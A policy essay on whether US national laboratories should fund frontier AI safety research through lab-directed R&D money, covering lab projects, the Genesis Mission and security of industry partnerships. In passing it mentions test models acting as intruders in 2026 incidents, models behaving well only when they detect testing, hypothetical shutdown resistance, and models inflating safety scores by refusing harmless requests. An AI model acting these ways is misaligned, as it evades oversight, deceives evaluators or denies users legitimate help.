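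In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that under the order, NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of its own FFRDCs, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. They have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Much the same argument could apply to DOE's labs, though Los Alamos's close work with OpenAI would complicate it.

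In September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). By late October, CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale AI worked with the renamed center to develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, and the best answered about 67% of the questions correctly. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous. A company can evidently build a useful chemistry test, at least where the answers don't depend on classified information.

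### The Genesis Mission

DOE has put far more visible effort into the Genesis Mission, which, according to NIST, is supposed to double the productivity of American research within ten years. DOE's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform that will connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific data. Universities and companies take part alongside the labs, and in July 2026 DOE announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners.

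The program's first year produced 297 projects. In October, the Department of Energy awarded $159 million to 12 of the more advanced ones, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Nine of these deal with fusion, RNA, particle physics, underground reservoirs, rare-earth elements, enzymes, microchips, particle accelerators and quantum computing rather than AI safety. A few of the other projects may well include work on making models reliable or secure, but nothing in the awards suggests that frontier AI safety is a priority.

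In August 2026, NIST signed a second memorandum with DOE to join the Genesis Mission. This memorandum is about using AI, unlike the 2024 one, which was about testing it for danger. NIST will contribute projects on using AI agents to manufacture drones and to defend infrastructure from cyberattacks, and the two agencies will coordinate on biotechnology, quantum science and materials.

### The security of working with AI companies

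Close partnerships between labs and AI companies could give foreign spies more to steal. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, by Jacob Wentz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, says that the labs' weapons systems run on closed networks, but that staff may train models, prepare data and work with partners on less protected systems. A hacker looking for a company's AI model there might also find information related to nuclear weapons.

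Wentz worries that American officials could mistake such a theft for an attempt to scout nuclear systems, and respond much more forcefully than they otherwise would. That risk might deter some hackers, but it would make a break-in more dangerous. Better defenses at the labs could also push attackers toward partners with weaker security. Wentz points to Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, which has used stolen digital keys and hijacked cloud accounts to reach valuable data.

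Wentz still supports the partnerships, which could help the labs find flaws in the nuclear stockpile and detect cyberattacks. The paper recommends renewing the law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, and treating frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure. It also recommends that DOE check the identity of everyone who uses a planned cloud platform for scientific data, and keep the most sensitive data at the labs.

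Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to this argument. It is strongest against large data-sharing projects like the Genesis Mission, which connect many organizations. A safety test can involve far fewer people and systems, as when NNSA examined Claude in a top secret environment.

Wentz considers only human intruders, though, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggest that a model under test can also become an intruder. A lab that tests models for hacking skills would have to contain the model as well as keep out spies. The labs' experience with closed networks would help with both if they run the tests on those networks rather than on the more open systems they share with companies.

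## Should LDRD money pay for frontier AI safety work?

LDRD suits small, early research projects on frontier AI safety, and the labs have already funded a few projects close to this kind. It is unsuited to supporting a permanent testing service and too small to replace an appropriation from Congress. No prominent think tank, official or legislator appears to have proposed or opposed setting LDRD money aside for frontier AI safety, so the arguments on both sides have to be drawn from the LDRD rules, general writing about LDRD and the labs' record.

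### What LDRD already pays for

Oak Ridge finished about 95 LDRD projects in fiscal 2025, including six listed under artificial intelligence (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2026). The closest to frontier AI safety is "Artificial Intelligence Models Vulnerability Research at Scale" (project 11740). Edmon Begoli, who directs the lab's AI security center, is the first of its five listed researchers. The lab has published nothing else about the project because the results are Controlled Unclassified Information, which the government restricts even though it is not secret. Outsiders therefore don't know which models the team examined, how, or what it found. Given the center's other work, the team may well have tested frontier models.

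"Assurance of Artificial Intelligence for Science Applications" (project 11481) dealt with weather and water, though its title also suggests safety research. Seven researchers built models that forecast the flow of water into reservoirs up to 30 days ahead. They added an estimate of each forecast's uncertainty and an analysis of the factors behind it, to give hydropower dam operators more reason to trust the result. Another of their models classified river floods with 92% accuracy and storm surges with 93%. The team also built a large weather model and ran it across 65,536 graphics processors on the lab's Frontier supercomputer. Some of these methods, such as estimating uncertainty, might be useful elsewhere. But a flood model doesn't take instructions from strangers and can't mislead its developers, so the project has little bearing on whether a frontier model would behave as intended.

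Of the other four AI projects, three used AI to defend computers and networks. One of those three put very small models on cheap microcontrollers so that household gadgets and power-grid devices could detect attacks by themselves. The remaining project tested a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures. So at most one of the six AI projects concerned frontier models.

Oak Ridge has also used LDRD money to study a general-purpose language model. *Scalable workflow for evaluating and optimizing large language models* (2025) describes a system that downloads open models, collects their answers and scores them for trustworthiness. The researchers used it to compare the truthfulness of Meta's Llama 3.1 with that of versions they had compressed to run with less computing power. This is much closer to frontier AI safety work than flood forecasting is, although Llama 3.1 was no longer among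 the most capable models by 2025.

Kailkhura's *Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes a Livermore LDRD project from about 2020 on models that fail when conditions change after training, for example because a camera lens is dirty or an attacker has altered the input. The project aimed to build models with mathematically guaranteed resistance to such changes, and tools for finding faults in models that were already trained. This was safety research, but on an older kind of AI. Such guarantees are much harder to give for a language model, which has to handle almost any text.

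Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory states that LDRD funds projects on "different aspects of safety", and describes two 2024 studies in which its staff took part. In the larger one, led by Lehigh University, researchers tested 16 general-purpose language models, including ChatGPT, on 30 public datasets and found none fully trustworthy. The best model at recognizing stereotypes was right only 65% of the time, and some models earned good safety scores partly by treating harmless requests as dangerous. In the other study, researchers compared five ways of compressing models and found that storing a model's numbers less precisely usually harmed its trustworthiness less than deleting some of them. The studies show that Livermore can do this work, but the lab doesn't state that LDRD paid for either one.

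Much of the lab's LDRD work on AI is for its own science. For example, *FY25 LDRD Project Accomplishments* (Wheeler, 2026) describes a radiation detector that cut nuisance alarms about tenfold by combining its readings with data from cameras and laser scanners. The researchers also found a way to remove unsuitable data from a trained model without retraining it, and suggest that this could help when somebody has poisoned the data. Their method works on random forests, which are collections of simple decision trees, and there is no obvious way to apply it to a large language model.

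Only a handful of known LDRD projects at Oak Ridge and Livermore concern general-purpose models, and none is clearly about the most capable ones. These two labs ran 464 of the 2,648 LDRD projects in fiscal 2025, so other labs may have funded similar work. The LDRD rules evidently allow AI safety research, so lab staff may have proposed little of it on frontier models, or lab directors may have preferred other projects.

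### Starting before Washington does

A lab director can fund a new idea before any federal agency has a program for it. IFP's *Lab-Directed R&D at the National Labs* (2025) makes this its main argument and compares lab directors to venture capitalists. Berkeley made its CRISPR grant four years before Jennifer Doudna's prizewinning paper. Argonne, Berkeley and Oak Ridge used LDRD money to build "self-driving" labs, in which AI chooses experiments and robots carry them out, several years before the government announced programs for them. Private companies have since raised large sums for the same idea.

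One Nobel Prize is weak evidence about the typical LDRD project, because the labs fund more than 2,000 a year. The self-driving labs are a better example, since three national labs independently saw the same opportunity. Neither example closely resembles frontier AI safety, which AI companies, universities and government institutes already work on, and the companies have the best access to the models. LDRD would be early mostly in areas that others cannot easily enter, such as designing tests that depend on classified knowledge or finding ways to contain a capable model on a closed network.

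LDRD is also fast only by government standards. Berkeley Lab asked for fiscal 2027 proposals in November 2025, eleven months before that fiscal year began, and its last deadline was in April 2026. AI companies released several new models in the meantime. Livermore can move faster by starting one-year feasibility studies in the middle of a year to respond to new problems. It funded 34 such studies in fiscal 2024, according to Mosley (2025), *FY24 LDRD Annual Report*. Even the annual process is faster than Congress, which has yet to pass any of the main bills that would have the labs test AI.

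LDRD can also help a lab recruit and keep people. Bhavya Kailkhura, who led Livermore's project on trustworthy machine learning, arrived as an intern in 2015, became a staff scientist in 2018 and now leads the "Safe and Responsible AI" area at Livermore's Data Science Institute, according to the lab's *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery*. We can't tell from one career whether LDRD made the difference, but researchers who can pursue their own ideas have one more reason to stay. Oak Ridge has an LDRD program for new staff with skills the lab badly needs, which supported six projects in fiscal 2025 at an average of about $284,000 each. The lab could use it to hire an alignment researcher, though a leading AI company could easily offer more money.

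A successful project may then attract a permanent sponsor. The Materials Project, a database that scientists use to design batteries and computer chips, began with LDRD money at Berkeley. It now has more than 650,000 registered users and is a core DOE program. An AI safety project would have fewer potential sponsors. CAISI had little money in mid-2025, and NNSA can pay only for AI work that serves its nuclear security missions. The Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security are more likely sponsors, since both already work with Oak Ridge's security center. Without a sponsor, the lab would have to drop the work after about three years or find a new question that justified another LDRD project.

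### Who pays and who chooses

LDRD money comes from customers who are paying the labs for other work. A fusion program or a Defense Department office might reasonably ask why it should pay for research on whether chatbots deceive people, but the rules require only that each group of customers gets its money's worth from the lab's projects as a whole. Energy Secretary Chris Wright affirmed in the department's fiscal 2025 report that LDRD paid for by other agencies supports research that benefits their programs.

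Frontier AI safety work could pass this test fairly easily at most labs. The labs' customers increasingly use general-purpose models, and an engineer who asks one to check a reactor design needs to know when it is wrong. The benefit is harder to show for research on distant risks, such as a future model that resists shutdown, and a lab would probably have to justify that research as national security work. The NNSA labs hold most of the LDRD money but have the least freedom in spending it, because it comes largely from weapons funds and the newer restriction on NNSA's AI spending may also apply to it.

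Using LDRD also raises the question of who should set priorities. If frontier AI is as dangerous as many supporters of these proposals believe, Congress should arguably debate the problem openly and pay for the work directly. Funding it from a charge on unrelated research would let Congress avoid that decision. It would also make the work harder to oversee, as the vulnerability project at Oak Ridge shows. Members of Congress can read its title in DOE's annual list, but to judge whether the money was well spent, they would have to ask for restricted results.

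I think this is a good objection to relying on LDRD, but not to using it at all.

 A few small projects would not stop Congress from appropriating money later, and their results could help it decide what to buy.

Supporters might instead ask DOE or Congress to reserve a fixed share of LDRD for AI safety. That would undo much of what makes LDRD useful. The Atomic Energy Commission let its labs choose some of their own research so that they could respond quickly to new science and keep good people. IFP's case for LDRD rests on the same idea, that people close to the research choose better than officials in Washington. A reserved share would turn LDRD into an ordinary federal program funded in an unusual way. It would also set a precedent for other causes with supporters in Congress to seek shares of their own.

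A lab director can encourage the work without any such order. Oak Ridge's largest LDRD program had twelve research themes in fiscal 2025, including fusion, enzymes and AI, and at least three ended that year. The AI theme already calls for "secure, trustworthy, and energy-efficient" systems. The director could add frontier AI safety to that theme or create a separate one, and let staff compete with their own proposals. If the proposals were poor, the lab could fund something else.

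### Research or a testing service

A government that wants to test every important model needs permanent staff, a secure place to work and yearly funding. LDRD provides none of these reliably. Its projects are temporary and must do novel research, so repeated routine tests of models for nuclear risks would not qualify. If CAISI were already paying a lab for such tests, the lab could not use LDRD money to add to that budget.

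LDRD money could, however, pay for inventing a test. Nobody yet has a dependable way to tell whether a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested, and a three-year project on that problem would fit the rules. In Oak Ridge's work on Llama 3.1, for example, LDRD paid to develop the workflow, and an agency that wanted to run it on each new release could pay for that itself.

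Small project budgets are less of a problem for this kind of research than limited access to the best commercial models. Oak Ridge's seed projects averaged only about $135,000 in fiscal 2025, which is enough to try out an idea but not much more. But Livermore's 22 strategic initiatives took 39% of its LDRD money in fiscal 2024, or roughly $3 million each. A project can also use equipment worth far more than its budget, as the flood researchers did when they ran their weather model on Frontier. Without an agreement with the developer, however, researchers can study only open models or send questions to a closed one from outside, so they can't do most interpretability research on the leading systems.

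### Competition from the Genesis Mission

AI safety would compete with DOE's own AI program for LDRD money. In an essay on the Genesis Mission, IFP puts DOE's early awards for its computing platform at $320 million, with another $294 million available to research teams. Most of this comes from DOE's regular appropriations or from LDRD, but IFP doesn't say how much comes from LDRD.

IFP warns DOE against putting "all of its chips" into the Genesis Mission, and wants it to keep funding small ideas that come from the labs. That approach would protect an unfashionable AI safety project as much as an unfashionable biology one. The Genesis Mission could also create demand for safety research, because scientists who let AI agents run experiments will need to know when the agents are likely to fail. A lab could cite that need to justify some work on frontier models. But it would probably favor research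 on reliability over research on deliberate misuse or loss of control, because an unreliable agent spoils experiments now.

### What the money would buy

The average LDRD project cost about $380,000 in fiscal 2025. One percent of all LDRD money is about $10 million, which is about CAISI's whole yearly budget in mid-2025 and enough for 26 average LDRD projects. This estimate assumes that AI safety projects would cost the same as others and that all 17 labs would contribute equally.

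If legal limits kept the NNSA labs from taking part, the figure would be much lower. The other 14 labs spent $337 million on 1,422 projects, at a lower average cost of $237,000. One percent of their LDRD would be $3.4 million, enough for about 14 projects. That could support a small research community but not a national testing program.

Running the enlarged CAISI that the Federation of American Scientists proposed would cost the equivalent of roughly 7-15% of all LDRD each year, and setting it up would cost another 15-27% of one year's total. LDRD could not legally pay for a Commerce Department agency, but paying for equivalent work at the labs would mean giving up between 176 and 408 average projects every year.

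Congress or DOE could avoid those cuts by expanding LDRD. IFP wants Congress to raise the 6% ceiling and more labs to charge the maximum. If all 14 labs outside NNSA had charged 6% on their fiscal 2025 cost base of $11.76 billion, they would have raised $705 million, about $368 million more than they did. That base includes work for outside customers, and the calculation assumes they would have bought just as much at the higher price. If sponsors had fixed budgets, they could have bought less work, and the gain would have been nearer $347 million.

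Unless sponsors added to their budgets, all of that money would come out of their other work. Oak Ridge's charge on a $1 million study would rise from about $30,700 to $60,000. Customers outside DOE would pay nearly $60 million of the total increase, and those who use Idaho National Laboratory would pay the largest share. A higher rate by itself also wouldn't do much for AI safety, because lab directors would choose how to spend the new money and, judging by their record so far, would spend most of it on other science.
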